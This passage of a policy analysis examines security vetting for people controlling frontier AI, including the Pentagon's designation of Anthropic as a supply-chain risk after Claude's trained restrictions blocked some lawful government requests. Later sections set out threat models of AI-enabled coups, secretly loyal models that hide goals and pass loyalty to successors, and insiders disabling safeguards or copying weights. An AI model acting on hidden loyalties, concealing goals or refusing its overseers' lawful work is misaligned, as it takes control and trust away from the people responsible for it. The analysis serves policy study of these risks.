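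The controls were policy for a time, but a general ban on foreign staff has not been adopted. Just Security cites a report in *The Information*, a technology publication, that administration officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from the most advanced models. Industry objections kept the ban out of an executive order on AI that Trump signed in early June.

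The companies would lose many of their best people under such a ban. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. A ban would affect a smaller share, because the estimate includes naturalized citizens, permanent residents and Americans with foreign degrees, whom export rules do not treat as foreign persons. But the companies recruit heavily abroad, and China is competing for the same researchers.

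### Contacts and conduct instead of nationality

Just Security proposes that companies judge foreign employees mainly by what they do and whom they deal with. The test comes from American arms export rules, under which nationality alone does not rule out access to military technology. In certain cases, a company can instead check whether an employee has "substantive contacts" with countries of concern, such as regular travel there, continuing ties to their agents or citizens, and business or financial interests.

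The amount of checking would depend on how much harm a person could do. Most employees would need only a check of immigration status and government watch lists. Those who use unreleased models, or test whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks, would get a closer review of their foreign contacts. The few who could move model weights or turn off safeguards would face scrutiny based on SEAD 4, the government's clearance criteria, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous checks.

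Suppose one engineer is a Chinese citizen who left China at ten and has no family or money there, and another is an American who secretly consults for a company in Shenzhen. A rule based on nationality would exclude the first and miss the second. A review of contacts might judge both correctly, but it would still burden immigrants most, since a researcher who visits her parents in Shanghai every year has regular travel and continuing contacts by any definition. The reviewer would have to ask whether those ties create a real risk of pressure, as SEAD 4 requires for foreign relatives.

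The Just Security proposal still considers nationality in some cases because existing law does. Some work would need a license for each foreign employee, and American policy is to refuse licenses for Chinese citizens to receive military technical data. The proposal would bar Chinese citizens from tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, but not from advanced models in general.

California law is another obstacle. Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in the state. An employer there that commissions an outside investigation of an applicant must disclose its nature and scope, get written permission and let the applicant request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because "a counterintelligence assessment is not something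 that should be shared" with a job candidate. A candidate who is a spy could learn from the report what investigators know. Thiergart and colleagues also list the California statute as an unsolved problem, because it may limit how closely companies can monitor staff.

But the right to a copy also protects honest applicants, who can find out if an investigator has confused them with someone else. Just Security suggests two ways around the law. Congress could override only the conflicting state procedures, and only for defined sensitive jobs, or the government could keep the intelligence to itself and send the company a recommendation about access.

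That second arrangement is uncomfortably similar to MI5's with the BBC, in which the employer could not judge the warnings and rejected candidates could not correct them. A narrow federal statute would be safer if it gave applicants some substitute for seeing the report, such as a cleared lawyer who could read it for them.

### Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

In early 2026 the Pentagon judged a whole company unreliable, designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The designation followed a dispute over Anthropic's contracts, which barred the use of the company's Claude AI models for lethal autonomous warfare and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and Anthropic refused to drop the limits.

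Under a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases, the designation lets an agency stop buying from a supplier and also bar its other contractors from using that supplier in work for the agency. The head of the agency must first find that this is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The agency must also give the supplier notice and a chance to respond beforehand, unless national security urgently requires it to act at once.

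Anthropic challenged the decision, and on September 25 a federal appeals panel upheld it two to one. Gregory Katsas, who also wrote the ruling against the FBI agent Jason Lee, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Unlike Lee, Anthropic could get a court to review the decision, because Congress had given suppliers that right. Katsas therefore examined the Pentagon's reasons and found "ample support" for them.

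Those reasons concerned control of the software. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The company and the Pentagon had also argued over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation that was already under way. Katsas concluded that this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work as needed. In his view, ending the contract would not have solved the problem, because other contractors could still build Claude into the Pentagon's systems.

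The majority also rejected Anthropic's constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had promptly told the company of its decision and given it a fair chance to contest the decision afterward. And it held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential, not because the company supported more regulation of AI.

A federal court in California had ruled differently in August on a parallel designation under another law. It found that designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The two rulings can both stand because they concern separate designations, but they differ on why the Pentagon acted against the company, even though both designations arose from the same dispute.

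The Pentagon has the stronger argument about reliability. A commander who has planned an operation around software needs to know that it will work, and a supplier that reserves the right to refuse some lawful uses is less dependable, however good its motives. That alone does not make the supplier a security risk in the usual sense. The statute defines the risk as someone's ability to "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Most of those words describe covert action by an enemy, whereas Anthropic had stated its limits in the contract. The majority's reading depends mostly on the broad final phrase, "otherwise manipulate."

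That reading could also apply to other leading developers, since they too train their models to refuse some requests. In October, *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticized the ruling for widening the definition of a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors less certain of where they stand. Employees of OpenAI and Google, two of Anthropic's main competitors, had filed a brief supporting Anthropic.

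On October 13 Anthropic asked all the court's active judges to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also says he skipped the advance notice Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarizes the company's broader warning that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

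The June memorandum settled part of the underlying dispute in the government's favor by ruling out suppliers that can disable or alter a system without approval. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen and Michael Horowitz both connect the memorandum with the Anthropic case. Nguyen, the former NSA official who was on Gabbard's list of 37 people stripped of their clearances, writes that the memorandum leaves open who decides what the military may lawfully do with AI, and he thinks Congress should set the limits. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks what the country gains by depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies.

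The full court had not decided by November 20 whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

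## Whether vetting for control of AI would favor loyalists

Whoever vets the people who control frontier AI will have to decide whether to look for trustworthiness or for loyalty to a leader or party. A trustworthy person keeps secrets, follows rules and would refuse an unlawful order from anyone, while a loyalist would break the law for the leader or party. Both may protect model weights well against theft, so vetting can keep spies out and still give control of a powerful model to people who would misuse it if asked.

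The argument that vetting would favor loyalists runs as follows:

1. Whoever runs the vetting shapes what officials look for, by writing the criteria or by choosing the people who apply them.
2. Loyalty to a leader is easier to test than willingness to refuse that leader.
3. People who pass a loyalty test are less likely than others to refuse him.
4. So the screening can remove the people who would have stopped him from misusing AI.

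The American record supports the claim about who shapes the criteria. In 2022 FBI investigators asked whether an employee had voiced support for Trump, and in 2025 the bureau reportedly asked senior staff whether they had criticized its new director. The government's written clearance criteria were the same both times.

Loyalty is easy to test because people leave a record of it. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal personnel files with voter registration records to measure the partisan leanings of almost two million government employees. A vetting office with the same records could do the same. There is hardly any record of who would refuse an unlawful order, since most people never receive one. An interviewer can ask, but any sensible candidate will say that she would refuse, and a leader who wants obedience has no reason to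 hire candidates he believes would do so.

The weakest step is the claim that loyalists refuse less often. Nobody seems to have measured how well political loyalty predicts obedience to an unlawful order, and some loyal people do refuse. Vice President Mike Pence stood by Trump for four years, then declined in January 2021 to reject electoral votes. A civil servant with no politics may do whatever her superior tells her. A candidate's party registration reveals little about her obedience, but asking her whether the 2020 election was stolen reveals more, because it shows whether she will say something false to please the leader.

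### A worked example

Suppose that 60 percent of the candidates for posts controlling a powerful model would refuse an unlawful order, and the rest would carry it out. Suppose also that a loyalty screen passes 30 percent of the refusers and 70 percent of the others. Out of every hundred candidates, it would admit 18 refusers and 28 others. Refusers would fall from 60 percent of the candidates to about 39 percent of the people admitted.

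Suppose the leader needs five insiders to disable the model's safeguards and copy it to a private server, and any one of them can stop him by refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that five unscreened people all comply is 0.4 to the fifth power, or about 1 percent. After the loyalty screen, it is about 8 percent. The screen makes the leader about eight times as likely to succeed, although at least one person would still refuse more than nine times in ten.

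All the pass rates are invented, and the result is sensitive to them.

| Screen | Refusers who pass | Others who pass | Refusers among those admitted | Chance that five all comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 60% | 1.0% |
| Strict loyalty test | 30% | 70% | 39% | 8.4% |
| Mild loyalty test | 50% | 60% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Debts and foreign ties | 80% | 80% | 60% | 1.0% |
| Past conduct under pressure | 70% | 50% | 68% | 0.3% |

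A check on debts and foreign ties does not favor loyalists, because it is equally likely to reject people who would refuse an improper order and people who would obey it. A test of past conduct might help. An investigator could ask former colleagues whether a candidate had followed the rules when a manager wanted her to break them. Their answers would be some evidence of how she would respond to a worse order. But managers remember people who resisted them as difficult, so a conduct test that relies only on the manager's account can become a loyalty test.

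Every insider in the example also has a veto, which real insiders may not have. If the leader can dismiss anyone who refuses and try someone else, he will go through an average of twelve or thirteen unscreened people, or about eight screened ones, to find five who comply. Refusal then only delays him, though everyone he dismisses leaves knowing what he wanted.

### When people watch each other

The assumption that five people decide independently is also doubtful, because someone considering refusal will wonder what the others will do. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how people could use AI to seize power, explains this problem in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. The book treats a military coup as a coordination game. Soldiers don't want to fight their own side, so they join whoever they expect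 to win, and the plotters' main task is to convince them that the coup has already succeeded.

That is why plotters seize radio stations. They may also call the senior officers together, announce that everyone present supports the coup, and wait. Some may be appalled, but nobody wants to object alone, and the silence persuades each officer that the others have agreed. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could succeed this way against a majority that preferred the old government, as long as its members did not know how many they were.

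This can make unanimous compliance much more likely even when nobody has screened for loyalty. Suppose that half the time resistance looks hopeless and only 30 percent of people would refuse, and the other half it looks promising and 90 percent would. The average refusal rate is still 60 percent, but the chance that five people all comply is now about 8 percent, the same as with the strict loyalty test and independent decisions.

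Dependence can also work in the other direction, if one open refusal gives others the courage to follow. A loyalty screen makes this less likely, an effect the table does not include. An employee who knows that all her colleagues passed a loyalty test will expect to be alone if she refuses, even if several of them lied to pass it and privately agree with her.

### Why insecure rulers choose less able aides

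A leader who insists on loyalty usually has to give up some ability. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explained one reason in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach calls the first model of this trade-off in autocracies. In the model, a ruler relies on an aide, the vizier, to protect him from plotters, who try to win the aide over. A competent aide is better at telling which plots are strong enough to succeed, which makes him more useful to the ruler but also better at judging when he would gain by joining one.

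A simplified case with invented numbers shows the effect. Suppose 30 percent of plots would succeed with the aide's help, and an aide joins a plot only if he thinks it will probably succeed. An incompetent aide can't tell which plots would succeed, so he gives each one a 30 percent chance and never joins. A competent aide recognizes the plots that would succeed and joins them. A ruler this insecure is safer with the incompetent aide. If only one plot in a hundred could succeed, the ruler would have little to fear from a competent aide and could benefit from his talent.

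Another reason, according to Zakharov (2016) in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, is that able subordinates have better alternatives. Subordinates who could easily find another good job lose less if the ruler falls, so they make less effort to keep him in power. By that reasoning, leading AI researchers would be among the hardest people to keep loyal, because so many employers want them.

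These models are deliberately crude. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), a co-author of the viziers paper calls its model a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but is often useless for precise forecasts. The model also concerns treason, and an official who refuses an unlawful order is not a traitor. But an insecure leader may not care about the difference, since in both cases the official has put his own judgment above the leader's wishes.

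### Patronage in the British Empire and Brazil

Studies of patronage, in which politicians fill public jobs at their own discretion, show how connected appointees perform. In theory they could do well, because a minister may know things about a friend that a hiring board cannot discover and may need to supervise a loyal subordinate less.

Xu (2018), in *The Costs of Patronage*, tested this on the governors of British colonies between 1854 and 1966. Until 1930 the minister responsible, the Secretary of State for the Colonies, could appoint whomever he liked. Xu counted a governor as connected to the minister if they shared ancestors, both belonged to the aristocracy, or had attended the same elite school or university. Ministers changed about every three years, while a governor's term lasted six, so a governor could be connected to one minister and not to the next while serving in the same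 colony. This let Xu compare the same governor with and without a connection.

Connected governors earned 10 percent more because they got the better colonies, which were larger, closer to London and less deadly to settlers. They also performed worse while connected. *The costs of public sector patronage*, Xu's summary of the study in Microeconomic Insights, reports that a governor raised 4 percent less revenue a year while he was connected to the minister, mainly because he granted more tax exemptions to the settler elite. Investment in public goods such as infrastructure also fell. After a reform in 1930 gave an independent board a say in appointments, both the salary advantage and the performance gap disappeared. Xu (2017), an earlier version of the study, also reports that governors were less likely to receive public honors while connected, and that newspapers were more likely to associate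 them with social unrest.

Nobody had tested these governors for loyalty, and raising more revenue from a colony is not necessarily good for the people who live there. The results are still useful because they separate the effect of having a protector from differences between the governors themselves. The same governor did worse when he had a friend in London, perhaps because he had less reason to worry about his next post.

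Evidence from Brazil suggests that politicians favor their supporters for public jobs. Colonnelli, Prem and Teso (2020), in *Patronage and Selection in Public Sector Organizations*, followed about two million people who had run for local councils or donated to local campaigns between 1997 and 2014. They compared supporters of the winning party with supporters of the runner-up in mayoral elections decided by less than five percentage points, where luck largely determined which party won. About 22.5 percent of the losing side's supporters had public jobs. Supporting the winner raised that share by 10.5 percentage points, or 47 percent.

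The least competent supporters gained the most. Among council candidates, supporting the winner brought 38 percent less benefit to the third who had previously earned the most in private business than to the third who had earned the least. Winning also helped unqualified candidates more than qualified ones to get jobs that required a university degree.

Colonnelli and colleagues also tested two more flattering explanations. If mayors had wanted people who shared their beliefs, long-standing supporters should have gained more than recent party switchers, but both gained about equally. If parties had been good at spotting hidden talent among their own members, the members they hired should have kept their jobs after proving themselves, but many lost them as soon as their party lost an election.

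The result for people who switched parties is a reason for caution about loyalty screens, because a test that rewards displays of support will admit opportunists as well as believers. An opportunist may be less dangerous than a true believer while the leader looks weak, but will probably comply once the leader seems to be winning.

Other evidence from Brazil is less clear. Colonnelli and colleagues could not measure how well patronage employees did their jobs, and they cite a study of ordinary party members that found no significant evidence that the less competent gained more. They also cite research showing that school test scores fell after a change of party in local government, as less competent staff replaced the old ones. The World (2023) instead interprets changes in school quality after such transitions as a sign that appointees had been using their connections to improve services.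 Both explanations could be right, since a new party that replaces staff also removes their useful contacts. But The World finds that patronage does more good than harm only where politicians have some reason to care about public services, such as competitive elections.

### The case for political alignment

The best evidence in favor of hiring people who agree with the president comes from the study by Spenkuch and colleagues that matched federal employees with their party registrations. It covered more than 15,000 officers who oversee federal contracts. A change in the president's party can change whether an officer shares the administration's politics without changing anything else about her. The economists could therefore compare the same officer's contracts from years when she shared the administration's politics and years when she didn't.

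Contracts went further over budget when the officer and the president belonged to different parties. The extra overrun was about 1 percent of a contract's original value, or 6 percent of the average overrun. It was concentrated in large, uncertain contracts, where the officer's effort matters most, and it appeared around the changes from Bush to Obama and from Obama to Trump. Officers did not seem to get different work when the other party held the White House. Surveys of federal employees suggest that morale was the reason, because people reported working harder and identifying more with their agency's mission when their own party was in power.

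A president can reasonably conclude that enthusiasm matters. The result would probably apply to AI work too, since a researcher who despises the administration may not do her best for a military program. But a 1 percent difference is a small gain from replacing a workforce, and it would last only until an election put the new staff at odds with the president. The study measured cost and delay, so it cannot show whether an enthusiastic officer is more or less likely than a reluctant one to refuse an unlawful order.

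### What AI changes

People who want to seize power have always needed help. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, and each time somebody had to persuade soldiers to take part or at least to stay in their barracks. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this need if it surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking.

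The simplest danger is that AI replaces people who might have refused illegal orders. American soldiers are strongly opposed to breaking the law and expect their comrades to feel the same, so a president would struggle to find troops willing to help him stay in office illegally. Military robots, however, could obey one person. This could happen without a conspiracy at the start. In one of the report's scenarios, a country in a crisis buys robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict.

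An AI could also be secretly loyal to someone. The head of an AI company might tell the AI that does the company's research to build a next model that appears to serve everyone but is loyal to him. That model could then pass the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually the armed forces might buy one. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Davidson and his co-authors also worry that a few executives or officials could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone who opposed them.

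These dangers matter for vetting because they reduce the number of people who must cooperate. In the worked example, the chance that twenty independent people all comply is about one in 90 million without a screen and one in 20,000 with one, so a large group is good protection even if a leader has packed it with supporters. The chance rises from 16 to 37 percent with screening if two people are needed, and from 40 to 61 percent if one is enough. Security experts have good reasons to want very few people to have access to the model weights, but the smaller the group, the more it matters whom the vetting lets in.

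AI may also reduce the disadvantage of hiring loyalists. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a ruler who chooses loyal officials gets less competent ones, and in many governments that loss of competence has probably limited how far leaders favor loyalists. If AI did the planning and analysis, a mediocre loyalist with access to it might do the work of an able official.

The leader might eventually need no human help. Vetting would be useful only before that point, while people were still deciding whom the AI should obey. Davidson and his co-authors also point out that the leader could discard his human allies once he no longer needed them. Even loyalists who foresee this have a selfish reason to refuse to help him.

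### Spies and rival loyalties

AI staff still need vetting, because a spy who copied a model's weights could give a foreign dictator the same tools that a domestic leader might abuse. But a loyalty test is a poor defense against spies. A trained agent can register with the right party and praise the right executive orders, and has more reason to do so than an honest candidate. The strict loyalty test in the example also rejects more than half the candidates, in a field where good ones are scarce. Investigators are more likely to catch a spy by checking finances and foreign contacts and looking for lies on a questionnaire, and these checks need not favor the leader's friends.

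Company heads can select loyalists too. Forethought believes the greatest risk of secret loyalties comes from leaders of AI projects, especially once AI has replaced most of their employees. These leaders already make decisions of national importance. In 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release and let selected partners use it to repair their software first. This was a sensible precaution, but a private company decided who could have the model. Government vetting could be a check on an executive who wanted to surround himself with followers, provided he had no influence over the process.

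Vetting by both a company and the government could also make things worse. Suppose each applies the strict loyalty test from the example, the two tests work independently, and mostly the same people would refuse a president as would refuse a chief executive. Refusers would then fall to 22 percent of those admitted, and the chance that five insiders all comply would rise to 30 percent. If the two screens favor people with opposing loyalties, the result might be better than with either alone, because each faction would watch the other. But a president could also cite the danger of a coup by an AI company as a reason to put allies in charge of its vetting.

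### Written rules and career posts

Defenders of the present system can correctly point out that party affiliation is not a criterion in the clearance guidelines, so an applicant whom an official openly rejects for her vote has a rule to cite. The government has also filled most of its jobs without political selection. Spenkuch and colleagues found that the share of Democrats in the career civil service stayed nearly constant from 1997 to 2019, whoever was president, and that employees' politics had no visible effect on their promotions. If vetting always favored loyalists, that share should have changed with each election.

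Political appointees, by contrast, were 49 percentage points more likely to be Democrats under a Democratic president than under a Republican one. Whether vetting would favor loyalists therefore depends heavily on whether a future government treats the people who oversee frontier AI as career staff or as part of the president's team. The civil service figures are somewhat reassuring, but the data omit the names of law enforcement officers and staff in sensitive departments such as Defense, and they end before the introduction of the essay question and the new category of easily dismissed employees. A vetting scheme for AI companies would also start without the habits that restrain career adjudicators. Whoever carries out the June 2026 memorandum's offer of help with vetting will have to choose the criteria.

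Vetting for control of AI would also involve far fewer people. A president cannot take a personal interest in each of more than two million clearance holders, but the few dozen people with access to a leading model's weights could be listed by name, as the targets of most of the recent revocations were.

### Refusal built into the AI

If the greatest danger is an AI that obeys the wrong person, how developers design it may matter more than whom they hire. Davidson suggested on a Future of Life Institute podcast that companies and governments hand work over only to AIs that follow the law and company rules and report suspicious activity to several powerful people. Such an AI would resemble the refuser in the example, but a leader could not wear it down or threaten its family. Forethought also recommends independent audits for secret loyalties, military AI from several suppliers, and command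 arrangements in which no single person controls enough robots for a coup.

Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, is fairly optimistic about defending against them. He argues that defenders have structural advantages but still have work to do, including making sure that nobody can secretly alter a model's weights or training data. If he is right, technical checks could catch some of what vetting misses.

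The choice of people would still matter under these measures, because someone has to write the rules, run the audits and decide what an AI should do when two authorities disagree about the law. Forethought acknowledges that this is hard. An AI trained to follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules would give the writers enormous power, and one that deferred completely to a committee would let the committee stage a coup. A leader who could choose the auditors might find it easier to corrupt them than the model. Some of the measures would be hard for him to remove alone, such as contract terms that a company enforces technically, but the company's staff would have to be willing to enforce them against him.

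In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had a fair reason to doubt Claude's reliability, because the model's restrictions could block lawful orders. But even an AI that refuses only unlawful orders must sometimes judge an order unlawful when a commander insists it is lawful, and an official who wants the order carried out will call that AI unreliable too.

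## Safeguards against politicized vetting and how well they have worked

The people who control a powerful AI may have to refuse an order, and whoever gave it could use vetting to get rid of them. Governments have tried several safeguards against such abuse in ordinary security work. These have corrected a fair number of agencies' mistakes, but there is much less evidence that they can stop a determined president or minister.

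### Written criteria

Written criteria require officials to tie any refusal to a listed reason. The thirteen American guidelines do this reasonably well for ordinary applicants. But they are executive branch policy, so a president can have them rewritten, and Trump's revocations in 2025 mostly bypassed them.

A list also does little good if mere suspicion can satisfy it. Britain's Security Vetting Appeals Panel, which hears appeals from people who have lost a clearance, requires more than that. In *SVAP The Role and Jurisdiction of the Panel* (2024), its two senior judges reject the argument that an applicant is a risk because she may have lied. The organization must first produce reasonably credible evidence that she did lie, and stronger evidence if the allegation is more serious. It then needs to show only a realistic possibility that she will lie again. It usually has to let the panel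 see its evidence, too. Dorothy Bailey's loyalty board could hardly have met this standard, because it did not know who her accusers were.

The panel leaves the second step, deciding how much risk is too much, almost entirely to the organization. An official who wants to remove a critic can therefore look for one true and embarrassing fact about them and call the risk unacceptable. Written criteria cannot prevent this unless someone also checks how the organization treated other people with the same fact in their files.

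### Notice, reasons and a hearing

An accused person who is given reasons and a hearing has a chance to correct an agency's errors. The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals has the largest public record of such hearings, with published summaries of 627 cases for 2025. According to ClearanceJobs, most of the original refusals concerned money, and the office upheld most of them. Agencies may drop their weakest cases before a hearing, so these results don't show that the hearings were useless. The summaries also let applicants compare their cases with earlier ones.

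An agency can avoid a hearing simply by suspending a clearance and never making a final decision. In 1992 GAO found that about 11,500 people in the Army, Navy and Air Force, 70 percent of those under suspension on security grounds, had never had their cases heard by the central clearance offices. The problem has persisted. In 2024 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the department set no limit on how long an employee could wait without pay, as The Washington Times (2024) reported. The department changed its policy that July, though GAO thought the new version needed further revision.

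### Separating adjudicators from political leaders

Career adjudicators are supposed to decide cases without regard to what their superiors want. They have some protection against losing their jobs, but very little against being taken off a case. In March 2024 an FBI adjudicator drafted a memorandum recommending that the bureau restore the clearance of Marcus Allen, the Charlotte employee it had suspended after January 6. A month later the bureau moved her out of the adjudication division and took her off the case, according to an account that Empower Oversight quotes. The same account criticizes the earlier memorandum on revoking Allen's clearance for omitting his managers' statements that nobody had previously admonished him for sending emails like those at issue.

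Empower Oversight supported Allen, and the bureau may have had an innocent reason for the transfer. The bureau also restored Allen's clearance on May 31. Still, an adjudicator who saw a colleague have a case taken away after recommending an unwelcome result would probably be more careful about her own recommendations.

Separation also fails if leaders bypass the adjudicators. Gabbard's August 2025 memo ended 37 people's access, and there is no sign that an adjudicator had assessed each of them.

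### Britain's appeals panel

The Security Vetting Appeals Panel is the best-documented attempt to let outsiders review these decisions. Tony Blair's government set it up in 1997. Civil servants, police officers, members of the armed forces and contractors can appeal to it after losing an internal appeal. A senior judge, usually retired, sits with two lay members. They can recommend, but not order, that the organization restore a clearance or repeat the vetting.

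The panel heard 82 cases from 1998 to 2012, according to the government's *Triennial Review of the Security Vetting Appeals Panel*, by Sir Alex Allan. It upheld 22 percent of the appeals, or about eighteen, and rejected 63 percent. In the other 15 percent, the organization reconsidered the case or was advised to. Departments almost always followed the panel's recommendations, and Allan found no evidence that this had compromised security. Several departments told him that the panel's questions had uncovered important facts or led them to improve their procedures.

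A later review, *2019 Tailored Review of the Security Vetting Appeals Panel* (Baume, 2019), counted 39 more cases between 2014 and mid-2019. The panel cost only about £76,000 a year, but appellants waited an average of seven and a half months for a hearing. Baume reported that the outcomes "felt fair", but he lists no appellants among the people he consulted, who came from the panel, the government and the lawyers involved. He did not publish how many of the 39 appellants won, and the panel is exempt from Britain's freedom of information law.

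Most of the earlier cases concerned crime, lifestyle, money or false statements. They are good evidence that outsiders can correct ordinary mistakes without endangering secrets. But no prime minister seems to have used vetting against a list of opponents in those years, so nobody knows whether ministers would still follow recommendations they disliked. The panel was not created by statute, so a government could abolish it without asking Parliament.

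The *Security Vetting Appeal Panel Terms of Reference* (2024) also excludes job candidates, so the panel could not have helped the applicants whom the BBC turned away on MI5's advice. Staff of the intelligence agencies go instead to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears their cases in secret and without them. One contractor complained there after GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, refused him a higher clearance in 2019 without giving reasons (Investigatory Powers Tribunal, 2023).

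Canada has a similar arrangement. Its National Security and Intelligence Review Agency, created in 2019, hears complaints from people who lost a federal job or promotion because the government refused them a clearance. It too can only make recommendations. In *Thomson v. Canada* (1992), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a senior official could refuse a man a clearance even though the agency's predecessor had recommended granting it.

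### Protection for American whistleblowers

In October 2012 President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 19, which forbade agencies to use clearances to punish employees for lawful disclosures of wrongdoing. Congress later wrote the ban into statute. An employee who believes an agency has broken it complains first to the agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog. If that fails, she can ask the inspector general of the intelligence community to convene an external review panel of three inspectors general, but he can decline. Under *50 U.S.C. § 3236*, a panel can only recommend a remedy, and the head of the agency has 90 days to respond.

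The process has worked for some people. The Secret Service claimed that an employee named MacQueen was mentally unstable, exaggerated a minor vehicle incident, and revoked his clearance. After two and a half years, the Homeland Security inspector general vindicated him and recommended back pay and damages. ClearanceJobs reports that this was the first such complaint the office had upheld. In a 2024 case, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General found that a Navy official had recommended revoking a whistleblower's eligibility in a memorandum that contained inaccuracies, and that the official had a motive to retaliate.

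The Navy case also shows why this protection is better than an ordinary appeal. The inspector general looked for clear and convincing evidence that the official would have done the same if the employee had kept quiet, and did not find it. Doubt therefore counted against the agency, whereas in an ordinary clearance case any doubt counts against the employee. This would help someone like Nora, the invented analyst with the unreported lodger, because she had testified to Congress and an inspector general could look into how the agency had treated her colleagues.

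The outside panels have a much weaker record. The first met in 2016 to consider a complaint against George Ellard, who as the NSA's inspector general was supposed to protect whistleblowers there. The Pentagon's inspector general had not substantiated the complaint, but POGO's *NSA Watchdog Removed for Whistleblower Retaliation* reports that three other inspectors general overturned that finding. The complainant called the process "critical to my success", as quoted in Government Executive's *Why the NSA Inspector General Lost His Job (and Wants It Back)* (2016). Yet an article in files released by the NRO, the spy satellite agency, describes a government evaluation that found such outside reviews "basically never happened".

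The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2025) recorded ten new employee requests for panel review between October 2024 and March 2025, and no panel decisions. A year later, the office's *Semiannual Report* (2026) counted five new requests, three closed and 28 under evaluation, while one panel was waiting for its members. At three closures every six months, clearing those 28 would take almost five years even with no new requests. These totals include complaints about demotions and other punishments as well as clearances.

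Most of the people in the recent political disputes could not have used this process because it protects whistleblowing, which does not include criticizing a president on television. The statute also covers only government employees, so it did not protect Mark Zaid, a lawyer who represented whistleblowers. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argues that letting the government punish a whistleblower's lawyer would undermine the statute's whole design. That is probably right as a matter of policy, but it does not change whom the text covers. Because the statute restricts "agency personnel," it is also unclear whether it binds a president who gives the order himself.

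### Bills in Congress

In June 2025 Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, reintroduced a bill that would fill several of these gaps. According to Sen. Mark R. Warner's *Warner & Collins Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Establish Transparent Standards for Security Clearances* (2025), the bill would require agencies to decide by published criteria and forbid revocations that punish political views. It would also give government employees a statutory right of appeal and require the government to publish the results. The criteria would be the existing guidelines, which have never been part of a statute, according to ClearanceJobs.

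Three weeks later, Representative Dave Min and eleven other Democrats introduced the *Stopping Executive Clearance Unfair Revocation Efforts Act* (2025). According to Congress.wiki, it would extend the existing procedural protections from executive branch employees to everyone with a clearance. That would help contractors and lawyers like Zaid.

A third bill addresses the opposite abuse, in which a president gives allies access to secrets even though they failed their vetting. Rep. Don Beyer's *Beyer And Lieu Introduce Legislation to Stop Trump’s Exploitation* describes the bill, which he and Rep. Ted Lieu proposed to set new rules for political appointees in the White House. If the president overrode a decision to deny, suspend or revoke someone's clearance, he would have 30 days to explain his reasons to Congress in writing.

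None of the three appears to have become law. Warner and Collins first introduced theirs in 2019. Min's bill went to the House Oversight Committee on the day he introduced it, and Congress Docket's *Stopping Executive Clearance Unfair Revocation Efforts Act* listed no further action a year later. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Trump could also veto any bill that passes, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

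### Published figures

Statistics could reveal an agency that refuses unusually many people, but only if agencies count refusals the same way. In 2014 the NSA reported refusing 9.2 percent of clearances, the CIA 6.5 percent and the FBI 0.1 percent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Declined by 12% Last Year* (2015) notes an official warning that these rates might not be comparable. Since 2019 a statute has required separate counts of unfavorable decisions for new applicants and existing staff. But *Security Clearance Denial Rates* explains that ODNI's published figures cannot be used to calculate a denial rate because they combine new clearances with renewals.

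Even accurate totals would not reveal a small political purge, because Gabbard's 37 revocations would hardly show in a count that covers millions of people. Figures on how many people lost access without the normal procedure, and who ordered it, would be more useful. Min's bill would partly meet this need by requiring yearly public figures on why agencies refused or revoked clearances and what happened on appeal.

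### The risk of letting outsiders decide

Intelligence agencies have two serious objections to outside review. It could expose secret sources, and it could force an agency to trust somebody it still doubts. Some British officials told Allan that the panel knew less about their work and might accept risks they would not.

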